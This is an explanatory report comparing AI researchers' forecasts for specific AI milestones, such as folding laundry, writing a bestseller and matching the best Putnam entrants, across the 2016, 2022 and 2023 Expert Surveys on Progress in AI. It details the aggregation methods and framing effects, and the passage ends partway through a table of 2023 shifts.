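# How AI researchers' forecasts for specific milestones changed between the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys

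## The surveys and how a milestone's forecast date is calculated

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is a recurring questionnaire that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, sends to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences and in leading AI journals. Among other things, it asks them to estimate how soon machines will be able to do particular tasks, called *milestones*, such as folding laundry, writing a bestseller or matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition for undergraduates. Katja Grace has led the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 results had not been published when AI Impacts released its *FAQ* on the survey's methods in October 2025, so this comparison covers the first three rounds.

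The wording of the questions has hardly changed between surveys, so the answers can be compared to see how opinion changed. The period between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is of special interest because OpenAI released ChatGPT during it. The 2022 survey closed at the start of August that year, and the 2023 survey ran in October.

In a statement such as "researchers expect AI to write a bestseller by 2030", the year is calculated from several dozen or several hundred sets of answers, and no researcher stated it directly. Some features of that calculation affect how to interpret a change in the year.

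### Who answered

| Survey | Fieldwork | Authors who had published at | Contacted | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | May–June 2016 | NIPS, ICML | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | June–August 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | October 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |

For the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) defined the population as everyone who had published at the machine-learning conferences NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML in 2015. The 2022 survey, which AI Impacts describes in *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), went to a random half of the authors at the same two conferences, because another research team was surveying the other half. The 2023 survey went to authors at six venues, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report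 it together with the 2022 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The section on statistical tests covers whether the wider range of venues changed the answers.

The organisers tried to keep people's views from affecting whether they took part. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. It offered $50, after a pilot in which a paid group responded at a substantially higher rate than an unpaid one. Still, Grace and colleagues found that industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as in a random sample of people who had not replied. This is a slight weakness in a survey about what the best-resourced laboratories could build, since most of those laboratories are in industry.

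Only a fraction of each survey's respondents gave forecasts for any one milestone, because the software kept the questionnaire short by assigning each person a few questions at random. In 2023, each person was asked about four of the 39 milestones, which produced around 250 estimates per milestone. The 2016 samples were much smaller, with 27 people giving forecasts for the bestseller, 30 for laundry and 45 for the Putnam competition. If the 2022 respondents also took four milestones each, out of 32, no more than about 90 people can have answered on any one of them. Because the respondents were mostly different people each time, a change between surveys reflects both changes of opinion and chance differences in who answered. Chance has the most effect where the samples are smallest.

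### What a milestone is

Respondents estimated when each milestone would become *feasible*, meaning that at least one of the best-funded laboratories "could implement it in less than a year" if it chose to. They were told to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to.

Under this definition, a task can be feasible before anyone has done it. A respondent who expects a laboratory to start work on a task in 2029 and succeed within a year should answer 2029 at the latest, and perhaps much earlier if laboratories could already do it but aren't interested. The definition also makes forecasts easier to confirm than to refute, because a working demonstration proves that the task was feasible by then, while the lack of one may mean only that no well-funded laboratory was interested.

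The milestone descriptions vary a good deal in how tightly they pin the task down. One of the tighter ones has a machine "outperform human novices on 50% of Atari games after only 20 minutes" of play, with no knowledge specific to the game. The Putnam milestone is nearly as firm: the system must do "as well as the best human entrants", in a contest with marked papers and published scores. For laundry the standard is the speed and quality of "the median human clothing store employee". That is a clear comparison, though a respondent had to guess which garments counted and whether a machine built for folding and nothing else would do. (The LEGO milestone, by contrast, rules out specialised hardware explicitly.)

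The bestseller milestone is looser. The novel or short story must be "good enough to make it to the New York Times best-seller list", but books reach that list through sales, which depend on the author's name and the publisher's marketing as well as the prose. Two respondents with identical views of AI could give different years if one read the milestone as a claim about quality and the other as a claim about the market. The milestone on questions without settled answers is looser still, because the system must "give good answers" and there is no human standard for how good they must be.

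This vagueness affects comparisons over time less than it affects the dates themselves, because respondents in each round read nearly the same text. There were small edits. In 2016 the description of the sorting milestone said that Neural Turing Machines, an early neural-network design with an external memory, had "not been able to do this"; by 2023 it said this of "the original" Neural Turing Machines. Other context was not updated. In October 2023 the milestone on recognising an object from a single picture still said that deep networks "currently" often need hundreds of examples. Grace and colleagues describe the 32 questions common to 2022 and 2023 as identical, so edits cannot explain changes between those two rounds.

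Two further questions concern machines that can do all human work. *High-level machine intelligence*, or HLMI, is achieved when machines working without human help can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". *Full automation of labor*, or FAOL, is achieved when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Some respondents were asked about HLMI and others about FAOL. In all three surveys, the forecast for FAOL was more than sixty years later than the one for HLMI, although the two should be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why. They point out that respondents reached the FAOL question only after forecasting the automation of particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.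 This report includes HLMI and FAOL mostly for comparison, and because analysts have examined them more closely than the narrow tasks.

### Two ways of asking

For each milestone, respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The software randomly assigned each respondent one of two question formats and used it throughout the questionnaire.

In the *fixed-probabilities framing* the survey supplied the probabilities, and respondents wrote down how many years it would take for the chance of the milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the *fixed-years framing* it supplied the years, normally 10, 20 and 50 from the date of the survey, and respondents wrote down the chance that the milestone would be feasible by each. (For HLMI the last figure was 40. That was a slip in an early round which the organisers kept for the sake of consistency.)

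The fixed-probabilities and fixed-years questions are logically equivalent, but respondents answered them differently. A person with settled beliefs could answer both from a single curve of probability over time. In 2023, however, the fixed-probabilities group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the fixed-years group put it 34 years away. The gap also appears in the raw answers, before curve-fitting. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that the median respondent in the fixed-probabilities group put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away, while the median respondent in the fixed-years group gave it a 30% chance within 20 years.

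In the 2016 survey, too, respondents who were given fixed years made later forecasts. Grace and colleagues searched the forecasting literature for evidence on which format is more accurate, found no clear guidance, and averaged the two, as did later rounds. Averaging is reasonable when one can't tell which format is wrong, but it makes the level of every published date depend on an even split between two groups who disagree systematically. With only fixed-years answers, the 2023 date for HLMI would have been 2057. Changes between surveys are more reliable as long as the gap between the formats stays about the same size, because each round combined the same two formats.

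### From answers to a date

To calculate a milestone's forecast date, the analysts fit a smooth curve to each respondent's three points, average all the curves, and find the year at which the average reaches 50%.

The curve is a cumulative gamma distribution, a standard choice for waiting times. It starts at zero probability on the day of the survey, rises, and flattens out as it nears 100%. Two numbers determine it, a shape *k*, which controls how sharply it rises, and a scale *θ*, in years, which stretches it along the time axis. For each respondent, a computer searches for the *k* and *θ* that minimize the sum of squared differences between the curve and the three stated probabilities.

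Suppose a survey in 2023 has only two respondents for some milestone. The early respondent expects it soon, and gives 2, 5 and 10 years for the 10%, 50% and 90% chances. The late respondent gives 20, 50 and 100. A gamma curve with shape 3 and scale 1.87 years fits the early answers to within a percentage point. For shape 3 the probability that the task is feasible after *t* years is

1 − e^(−x) · (1 + x + x²/2), where x = t/θ.

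Putting in 2, 5 and 10 years gives 9.4%, 50.0% and 90.2%. The late respondent's years are ten times larger, so the same shape with a scale of 18.7 years fits them equally well. The combined probability at each year is the mean of the two respondents' probabilities.

| Years after the survey | Early respondent | Late respondent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.3% | 25% |
| 10 | 90% | 2% | 46% |
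| 13 | 97% | 3% | 50% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 9% | 55% |
| 50 | 100% | 50% | 75% |

The average crosses 50% just short of 13 years out, in 2036. That year is the milestone's *50% date*, and the averaged curve is the *aggregate forecast*. The early respondent is nearly sure the milestone will be reached by 2036, while the late one thinks that very unlikely. Individually, they give it an even chance by 2028 and 2073, so the aggregate date matches neither respondent's and falls well before the midpoint of the two, which is about 2050.

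The analysts average probabilities rather than years because some people answer "never", which would distort an average of years. In 2023 the analysts entered such answers as 100 million years. For FAOL, by Adamczewski's count, the median fixed-probabilities answer for the 50% point was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000. When probabilities are averaged, a "never" adds a curve that stays at zero, which slightly lowers the highest value the average can reach. If the late respondent above had written "never", the average could have approached 50% without reaching it.

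Between two surveys, the combined date can move by much more or much less than an individual respondent's forecast. If the early respondent halves every answer, to 1, 2.5 and 5 years, and the late one changes nothing, the combined date falls by five years, from almost 13 to about 8, although the early respondent's own even-chance year moved by only two and a half. If instead the late respondent halves every answer, bringing the even chance forward from 50 years to 25, the combined date moves by less than three years. Small changes in the average probability can move the combined date a lot because the average in the table rises only from 46% to 55% between the tenth year and the twentieth.

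With 250 respondents who hold many different views, the averaged curve is usually steeper around the middle than it is with two. FAOL is an exception. Adamczewski found that respondents' probabilities of FAOL by the 2080s formed two clusters, one near zero and the other near certainty, and that the averaged curve reaches 50% in the 2110s but doesn't reach 80% until 2843. The flatness of this curve is probably part of the reason the FAOL date has jumped by decades between surveys, so such a jump may not reflect an equally large change in respondents' views.

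The fit also introduces errors, because a curve with two adjustable numbers generally cannot pass through three points. When it fails, it tends to match two of them and miss the third badly. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent gave a 90% chance by 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%. When he tried more flexible curves that passed through all three points, the aggregate changed only slightly. Using the median respondent's probability at each year instead of the mean changed it a great deal, though he had very little confidence that this was an improvement.

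His tests centred on human-level AI, which most respondents place decades away. Forecasts for near-term milestones are more sensitive to the choice of curve under the fixed-years framing. Given that framing, someone with the early respondent's beliefs would answer roughly 90%, 100% and 100% for years 10, 20 and 50. The curve with shape 3 matches those answers and reaches 50% at 5 years. But a curve with shape 1 gives 90%, 99% and 100%, which is almost as close, and reaches 50% at 3 years. The answers contain almost no information about the years before year ten, so the probabilities for those years depend on the choice of curve. Many milestones had 50% dates within a decade in 2023, and the average movement between 2022 and 2023 was about a year, so a two-year ambiguity per respondent is not trivial. It should partly cancel out when the surveys are compared, because the same ambiguity was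 present in every round.

Gamma curves also cannot assign any probability to dates before the survey. A respondent convinced that a task was already feasible could only enter a very small number of years, and the 50% date would still fall after the survey. The organisers kept asking about every milestone from 2016, whether or not they believed AI had already reached it. Forecasts for milestones that were close to being reached therefore had little room to move earlier, however much opinion changed, which is known as a *floor effect*.

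Before fitting, the analysts discarded answers that made no sense, such as probabilities that fall over time, and corrected answers that gave a calendar year instead of a number of years. In 2022 they replaced "never" with the longest time any other respondent had given. They handled it differently in 2023, and Grace and colleagues report that the number used that year made no difference to the results.

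### Dates and remaining time

Respondents think in years from now, but the 50% date is a calendar year. The *remaining time* is the number of years between the survey and the 50% date. The same answers can lead to different conclusions depending on which measure is used.

The 2016 survey's aggregate forecast put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 45 years away, in 2061. In the 2022 survey, the figure was 37 years. AI Impacts described this at the time as the timeline becoming about eight years shorter in six years. That is true of the time remaining, but six of those eight years had passed between the surveys, so a forecast that stayed at 2061 would have fallen from 45 years to 39. The forecast date moved one or two years earlier, to 2059 in AI Impacts' first write-up and 2060 in the later journal article.

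Conversely, someone might always feel that a technology is ten years off. Their estimate of the remaining time stays the same, but their 50% date moves one year later every year. From here on, *shift* means the change in the calendar date unless the text says otherwise, so this person's forecast counts as having shifted later.

A forecast's calendar date can also move later simply because the task has not been achieved yet, even if the respondent's beliefs about the technology have not changed. Suppose the early respondent answered in 2016 and gave an even chance of success by 2021. Her curve gave a 62% chance by 2022. If she judges in 2022 that the task is still not feasible, that part of the curve no longer applies, and half of the remaining probability lies after early 2024. Her date has moved three years later. If she had instead given the same curve in 2022, the shift by 2023 would be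 less than a month.

For example, the 2016 respondents put the laundry milestone 5.6 years away, around the end of 2021. The 2022 survey opened some months after that, so its respondents could not have forecast the same date.

Once a milestone has been reached, an earlier revision to its forecast date can be called an *undercorrection* if it went in the right direction but not far enough, or an *overcorrection* if it went too far. For example, a revision from 2035 to 2032 is an undercorrection if the task becomes feasible in 2026. It is an overcorrection if the task becomes feasible in 2034, because only one year of the three-year change was warranted. A single outcome is weak evidence either way, because even perfectly calibrated forecasters should see about half of their milestones arrive after the 50% date.

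## How milestone dates moved from 2016 to 2022

Most narrow tasks had a later forecast date in 2022 than in 2016. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare in their journal article on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 15 moved later and 3 moved earlier. This is odd because, between the two surveys, OpenAI built the language model GPT-3 and DeepMind's AlphaStar beat professional StarCraft players. Much of the shift to later dates comes from the passing of time and need not reflect any loss of confidence in AI.

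### The 2016 dates

The 2016 paper gives each milestone's 50% point as a number of years from the survey. The table converts these to calendar dates, counting from the end of May 2016, the middle of the fieldwork, so 2019.4 means about the end of May 2019. Grace and colleagues plot the 2022 dates on a chart without giving figures, so the last column shows only which way each date had moved by 2022. "Not counted" marks tasks that were probably outside their comparison.

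| Milestone | People forecasting in 2016 | Years away | 50% date | By 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at new Angry Birds levels | 39 | 3.0 | 2019.4 | later |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 37 | 3.6 | 2020.0 | later |
| Fold laundry | 30 | 5.6 | 2022.0 | later |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players | 24 | 6.0 | 2022.4 | later |
| Learn to sort long lists | 44 | 6.2 | 2022.6 | not counted |
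| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 33 | 6.6 | 2023.0 | not counted |
| Answer factoid questions using the web | 46 | 7.2 | 2023.6 | not counted |
| Transcribe speech in noise | 33 | 7.8 | 2024.2 | later |
| Translate text as well as a fluent amateur | 42 | 8.0 | 2024.4 | later |
| Staff a telephone banking line | 31 | 8.2 | 2024.6 | later |
| Write simple Python algorithms | 36 | 8.2 | 2024.6 | not counted |
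| Assemble any LEGO set | 35 | 8.4 | 2024.8 | later |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 38 | 8.8 | 2025.2 | later |
| Read text aloud like a voice actor | 43 | 9.0 | 2025.4 | later |
| Recognise an object seen once | 32 | 9.4 | 2025.8 | not counted |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 42 | 9.6 | 2026.0 | later |
| Answer open-ended factual questions using the web | 38 | 9.8 | 2026.2 | not counted |
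| Translate speech learned from subtitled films | 38 | 10.0 | 2026.4 | not counted |
| Answer questions without settled answers | 47 | 10.0 | 2026.4 | not counted |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | – | 10 or less | by 2026.4 | not counted |
| Explain its own moves in games | 38 | 10.2 | 2026.6 | later |
| Fake a new song by a particular artist | 41 | 10.8 | 2027.2 | not counted |
| Compose a Top 40 song | 38 | 11.4 | 2027.8 | later |
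| Make a video of a scene from a new angle | 42 | 11.6 | 2028.0 | not counted |
| Win a 5 km city race on two legs | 28 | 11.8 | 2028.2 | later |
| Play a random new game as well as a novice | 44 | 12.4 | 2028.8 | not counted |
| Work out the laws of a virtual world | 52 | 14.8 | 2031.2 | not counted |
| Translate a newly found language from one bilingual text | 35 | 16.6 | 2033.0 | not counted |
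| Beat the best at Go after equal practice | 42 | 17.6 | 2034.0 | later |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 27 | 33.0 | 2049.4 | earlier |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 45 | 33.8 | 2050.2 | earlier |
| Prove theorems publishable in top journals | 31 | 43.4 | 2059.8 | earlier |

The figure for grouping images is an inference. Grace and colleagues count 20 milestones forecast to have at least a 50% chance of being reached within ten years. Only 19 of the others qualify, so grouping images is presumably the twentieth.

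The 2016 forecasts put 29 of the 32 milestones within 18 years of the survey and the other three at least 33 years away.

### Eighteen tasks or thirty-two

The journal article refers to "18 tasks asked in 2016", but the 2016 survey asked about 32. In the article's January 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues write that all three surveys included the same 32 tasks, apart from minor edits. The published descriptions support this, since the 2016 list and the later one match task for task.

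The smaller number most likely comes from a chart in the 2016 paper, which shows 18 of the 32 milestones. Grace and colleagues picked those 18 because a short label could describe them accurately. They don't explain the number where they report the count, so this is a guess, though the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. If it is right, nobody has reported whether the other 14 moved earlier or later, and the ratio of 3 to 15 may not hold for all 32. One of the 14, the virtual-world task, had moved later by 2023, when respondents put it 12 years away, in 2035 instead of 2031.

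The article does not name the three tasks that moved earlier, but they can be identified. In 2023, respondents put the bestseller and the Putnam competition within ten years and publishable theorems 22 years away. All three dates were about 14 years or more earlier than in 2016. Very little of that change can have happened between 2022 and 2023, when the average movement was one year, with a standard deviation of two. Since only three tasks moved earlier, the other 15 all moved later. The "later" and "earlier" entries in the table are based on this reasoning.

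Changes in wording can't explain the pattern. The sorting and Atari descriptions changed only in their background remarks. The 2016 Atari description mentioned games that "have posed problems" for deep Q-networks, the method behind DeepMind's first Atari-playing system, and the later version changed this to "initially posed problems". That change should, if anything, have made the task sound easier, but the Atari date moved later.

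### Dates that had already passed

When the 2022 survey opened on 12 June 2022, four of the 18 dates from the 2016 survey had passed: Angry Birds, poker, laundry and, by about two weeks, StarCraft. The Angry Birds date therefore had to move at least three years later, whatever respondents thought of the technology.

The same effect applies more weakly to dates that are still in the future. Let S(t) be the probability, in the 2016 forecast, that a task is still infeasible after t years. If the task is still infeasible at the 2022 survey, 6.1 years later, the new 50% point is the time t* at which S(t*) is half of S(6.1).

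How far the date moves depends on how spread out the original forecast was. The table shows the shift for three milestones under two assumptions. The first is that the forecast follows the gamma curve of shape 3 used in the previous section's example, with most of the probability around the 50% date. The second is that the chance of success is the same every year, about 21% for Angry Birds.

| Milestone | 50% date in 2016 | New date, shape-3 curve | New date, constant yearly chance |
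|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | 2019.4 | 2023.6 | 2025.5 |
| Transcribing speech | 2024.2 | 2026.5 | 2030.3 |
| Publishable theorems | 2059.8 | 2060.0 | 2065.9 |

If the chance of reaching a milestone is the same every year, its forecast date moves later by the full 6.1 years, because the years already waited give no reason to think success is closer. With the more concentrated curve, near dates move much later and distant dates barely move. The second pattern resembles what happened because all the near dates moved later, but elapsed time cannot explain why the distant dates moved earlier.

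Disagreement among respondents can push a milestone's date back by more than the time that has passed, even if no one becomes more pessimistic. For example, if half the 2016 respondents expected the Angry Birds milestone within about 1.5 years and the other half within about 7.5, each with a shape-3 curve, the average would cross 50% at three years. If the milestone was still unmet in July 2022, almost all of the optimists' probability would be on dates that had passed, and nearly all the remaining probability would belong to the pessimists. The new date would be 2026.3, which is 3.8 years away instead of three.

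Most of the 2022 respondents had not taken the 2016 survey, so they were not revising their own earlier forecasts. But anyone who noticed in 2022 that no machine had mastered Angry Birds had the same evidence as someone revising a 2016 forecast, and would have had little reason to give a date as early as the 2016 group did.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a task nobody has done may still be feasible in the survey's sense. For example, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, who ran a separate survey of AI researchers in late 2019, report in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) that university teams with modest computing budgets won the Angry Birds competition in most years. They allow that a large laboratory might have managed the task if one had tried, but the competition's organisers suspected that it was not yet feasible.

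Machines had arguably mastered some of the tasks by 2022, and Zhang and colleagues regard two as achieved. Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat top human players at Texas hold 'em poker in July 2019, and DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on the Atari games in March 2020. Zhang and colleagues list several others that might have been feasible when they wrote, including the history essay, factoid questions and reading aloud, but they knew of nobody who had tested the latest language models on them. AlphaStar came close on StarCraft, ranking in the top 0.15% of players on the European server without beating the very best.

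These cases make it hard to interpret the count of 15 later dates as pessimism. The 2016 respondents expected poker at the start of 2020, and Pluribus arrived about six months before that. Yet the poker date in the 2022 survey could not be earlier than mid-2022, so a task achieved sooner than forecast is counted as having moved later. The Atari result is stranger because, if the reasoning above is right, the 2022 date was later than the 2016 date of early 2025, which was already five years after Agent57. Some respondents may not have known about Agent57, or may have doubted that it met the milestone's condition of using no game-specific knowledge.

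As a group, the 2016 respondents were not far off on timing. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the respondents' forecasts implied about four milestones (3.9, with a 95% interval from 1 to 7) would be achieved by the start of 2022. Two were, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### The three that moved earlier, and human-level AI

The bestseller, Putnam and theorem forecasts moved much earlier, against the general trend. Progress in language models is the obvious explanation for the bestseller. But these three milestones had the latest dates of all in 2016, and their forecasts came from only 27, 45 and 31 people. The most extreme results from such small samples tend to be partly due to chance, so a repeat survey would bring them closer to the rest even if nobody had changed their mind. Any such effect would make the shift look larger than the actual change in opinion.

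A problem with the 2016 answers would affect every comparison that starts from 2016. In the 2019 survey, the bestseller, Putnam and theorem dates were 24.7, 29.3 and 11.9 years earlier, respectively, than in 2016. This isn't independent support for the shift between 2016 and 2022, because both comparisons use the 2016 answers as their baseline. Respondents in 2019, 2022 and 2023 all gave much earlier dates than the 2016 group, but this doesn't show whether opinion changed quickly between 2016 and 2019 or the 2016 dates were too late to begin with.

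Whether a milestone's date moved earlier or later did not depend only on how far away it was. The dates by which respondents expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers (2027 in the 2016 survey), retail salespeople (2031) and surgeons (2053) all moved later, as did the date for full automation of labor, from 2138 to 2164. The date for AI researchers moved earlier.

The HLMI date barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060. Grace and colleagues first reported the 2022 figure as 2059, then as 2060, and attributed the difference to small code changes and better data cleaning, so the shift over six years is no larger than that correction. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) also described this aggregate as biased because it leaves out the much later dates respondents gave for full automation of labor.

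The HLMI forecasts suggest some added optimism even though the date barely moved. The 2016 forecast put a 10% chance of HLMI 9 years away and a 50% chance 45 years away. If we fit a single gamma curve to those two points and assume that six years have passed without HLMI, the 10% date becomes about 2030 and the 50% date about 2065. The 2022 survey gave 2029 and 2060. The 10% date is therefore about where the passage of time alone would put it, while the 50% date is around five years earlier. The five-year figure is rough because a single curve only crudely approximates an average of several hundred.

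### The 2019 survey

Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 2,652 authors at the 2018 ICML and NeurIPS conferences between mid-September and mid-October 2019. A technical error had left out some questions for part of the sample, so they sent a corrected version in March 2020. They received 524 responses (20%) and used 296 of them for the forecasts. They asked each person about three milestones, which gave an average of 36.5 forecasts per milestone. The list included several new milestones and 18 from 2016, 14 of which are among the 18 in the 2016 chart.

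The 2019 sample gave earlier dates than the 2016 respondents for 13 of the 18 milestones. Besides the bestseller, the Putnam competition and theorems, these included the LEGO set, the Top 40 song and the Atari games, which went from late 2033 to 2024. Angry Birds moved later, from 2020.6 to 2022.8, though respondents in both surveys expected it sooner than any other milestone.

Measured against the same 2016 respondents, forecasts for 13 of 18 tasks moved earlier by 2019, but only 3 of 18 did by 2022. At least nine of the 14 tasks common to both lists moved earlier in the 2019 comparison, so at least six changed direction between the two comparisons. The several differences in method are a better explanation than a change in researchers' optimism, since it would be strange for them to become more optimistic by 2019 and then lose that optimism during the years of GPT-3.

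In 2019 respondents estimated when a milestone would be "achieved and made public", whereas AI Impacts had asked when it would be feasible. Zhang and colleagues point out that the 2019 standard is harder to meet, since a laboratory has to choose to do the task as well as be able to. They reason that an earlier date under this standard must mean that beliefs had changed, while a later date might mean only that respondents expected a delay between a milestone becoming feasible and being achieved.

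The argument would be sound if nothing else had changed, but some task descriptions changed too. In 2019 the history essay was ten pages long and for a college class instead of a high-school one. The song and the novel had to reach the charts, whereas in 2016 they only had to be good enough to. Those changes make the tasks harder and strengthen the argument. The LEGO task became easier, at least as printed, because the robot had to use non-specialised hardware in 2016 but could use specialised hardware in 2019. Its earlier date may therefore not reflect any progress in robotics.

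In the fixed-years framing, respondents also gave probabilities for different years: 10, 20 and 50 years ahead in 2016, but 1, 5 and 10 years ahead in 2019. For a task that most people think is decades away, the new question covers only the first ten years, and the rest of the forecast is extrapolated from a fitted curve. The largest shifts, for the bestseller and the Putnam competition, involved tasks of this kind.

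Finally, the two teams combined the answers differently. AI Impacts averages people's probabilities at each year. Zhang and colleagues took the median of the respondents' shape numbers and the median of their scale numbers, and drew one curve from the pair. They preferred this method because it is less sensitive to outliers and has done better in research on forecasting accuracy, and they reanalysed the 2016 answers in the same way. The result shows how much a 50% date owes to the method:

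| 2016 forecast | Averaging probabilities | Median of curve parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | 2019.4 | 2020.6 |
| Poker | 2020.0 | mid-2021 |
| All Atari games | 2025.2 | late 2033 |
| Bestseller | 2049.4 | 2059 |
| HLMI | 2061 | 2058 |

Both columns use the same people's answers, but for Atari the choice of method moves the date by more than eight years, nearly as much as the reported shift between 2016 and 2019. A later baseline leaves more room for dates to move earlier, which probably accounts for part of the difference between the two counts. The comparison within the 2019 paper is still fair to the extent that it uses the same method for both years.

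The tests of significance were also inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly reassigned respondents at random to the two survey years and checked how often this produced a gap as large as the real one. They measured the gap with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference between the two probability curves in any one year, and the Wasserstein metric, which adds up the differences over the whole period. Under the Wasserstein metric, three individual milestones (grouping images, Putnam and Atari) had changed significantly, and so had the set as a whole. Under the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, no change was significant. The bestseller's shift of almost 25 years was not significant under either measure.

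AI Impacts did not rely on the 2019 results for its own comparison. It says much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable with the other surveys because so many questions were reworded or altered.

### Asking the same people twice

The 2019 project is more useful for tracking how the same people's forecasts changed, which AI Impacts' comparison between 2016 and 2022 could not do. Zhang and colleagues also wrote to all 352 people who had answered in 2016 and received 84 responses. After exclusions, they could match 49 people's HLMI forecasts and 41 people's milestone forecasts with the answers they had given about three and a half years earlier. This group received the original HLMI definition and the original years, so the two sets of answers are comparable.

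The recontacted group's HLMI date went from 2062 to 2076. The change was not statistically significant on either of the two measures above. The result also depended on the question format, as the same test gave a p-value of 0.03 for the fixed-years answers alone and 0.86 for the fixed-probabilities answers. If the shift reflected a real change of mind, both halves of the group should show some sign of it.

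Zhang and colleagues had fewer than ten matched pairs per milestone, so they could only test the milestones together, and they found no significant difference overall. Among people given fixed probabilities, the 2019 timelines were somewhat longer than the 2016 ones (p = 0.041), whereas the new sample's dates had mostly moved earlier. The recontacted group is too small for the two results to contradict each other outright, but they are a reason not to assume that the 13 earlier dates came from people changing their minds.

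When a survey uses a new sample, forecasts may change because people changed their minds or because different people answered. A change in who answered is a serious concern with AI researchers, because they disagree so widely. In 2016, respondents who took their first degree in Asia put HLMI 30 years away, while those who took theirs in North America put it 74 years away. A modest change in the mix of nationalities could move the combined date by years. Asking the same people again removes this problem.

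Asking the same people both times also gives a more precise estimate of the change from a small sample. Suppose answers have variance σ² in each year, and a person's answers in the two years have correlation ρ. The difference between the averages of two separate samples of n people has variance 2σ²/n. If the same n people answer both times, the variance is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. With a correlation of one half, 49 people asked twice give as precise an estimate as two separate groups of 98. But 49 people are still too few to detect a shift of a few years when individuals' answers differ by decades.

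Recontacting people has a weakness, because not everyone replies. Only 14% of the recontacted people who answered had studied in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not answer, so the group underrepresented the people who tend to expect HLMI soonest. It was also unrepresentative of the field by the time of the next AI Impacts survey, in 2022. That survey went to more than twice as many authors as the 2016 one, although it covered only half of those at the same two conferences. Most of the researchers whose opinions make up the 2022 dates were not in the 2016 population, so recontacting could not have shown what they would have said in 2016.

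## How milestone dates moved from 2022 to 2023

Most forecast dates moved earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after tending to move later between 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues compared the 32 milestones included in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys and found that the 50% date moved earlier for 21 and later for 11. The average shift was 1.0 year earlier, with a standard deviation of 2.0 years. The dates for human-level AI moved earlier by much more, 13 years for HLMI and 48 years for FAOL.

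### Events between the surveys

The 2022 survey closed on 3 August 2022, and the 2023 survey opened in the second week of October 2023. In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4, a more capable language model, in March 2023. In the same period, Google released Bard, Microsoft added a chat feature to its Bing search engine, and Anthropic released the first two versions of Claude.

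Two public letters also drew attention to the risks of AI. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of several leading laboratories, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Governments had also begun to act, but President Biden's executive order on AI came on 30 October, six days after the survey closed, so it cannot have affected the answers.

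Because one survey came before these events and the other after, the surveys can't show which events, if any, changed researchers' minds. Researchers' general sense of the pace of progress hardly changed between 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts asked respondents whether progress in their own area had been faster in the first or the second half of their time working in it. The second half was chosen by 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023.

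### The 32 tasks

Grace and colleagues print very few of the dates for either year, so the table below relies on the dates they give in the text and the order of the milestones in their charts.

One chart lists the milestones by their 2023 date. Respondents expected AI to be able to fine-tune a language model, a task new in 2023, by 2028, so the 16 older milestones listed before it have dates no later than that. AI Impacts gives a date of about 2030 for writing a bestseller. Respondents gave AI at least an even chance of being able to do all but six of the tasks within ten years, and four of those six were new. The older milestones listed after the bestseller therefore have dates between about 2030 and 2033, except for the virtual-world task (2035) and publishable theorems (2045).

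Another chart lists the milestones by how much earlier their dates moved between the surveys, largest shift first. Since 11 milestones moved later, the last ten listed should all be among them. The eleventh is probably the publishable theorems milestone, which is on a separate chart of distant milestones.

The last column of the table comes from a separate calculation that covers only respondents given fixed probabilities. After the analysts left out the most extreme answers, it shows how many years closer the 50% point was in 2023 than in 2022, measured from the date of each survey. The surveys' midpoints were 15 months apart, so a milestone whose date had not changed would be about 1.3 years closer. A smaller figure means the date moved later among these respondents, and a negative one means the milestone was further away than in 2022.

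| Milestone | Shift since 2022 | 50% date in 2023 | Years closer (fixed probabilities) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a New York Times bestseller | earlier | about 2030 | 6.1 |
| Translate a newly found language from one bilingual text | earlier | 2030–2033 | 2.5 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | earlier | 2030–2033 | 2.9 |
| Write simple Python algorithms | earlier | by 2028 | 2.5 |
| Answer questions without settled answers | earlier | by 2028 | 5.0 |
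| Answer open-ended factual questions using the web | earlier | by 2028 | 2.3 |
| Explain its own moves in games | earlier | 2030–2033 | 1.8 |
| Win a 5 km city race on two legs | earlier | 2030–2033 | 3.5 |
| Compose a Top 40 song | earlier | by about 2030 | 2.6 |
| Translate text as well as a fluent amateur | earlier | by 2028 | 2.7 |
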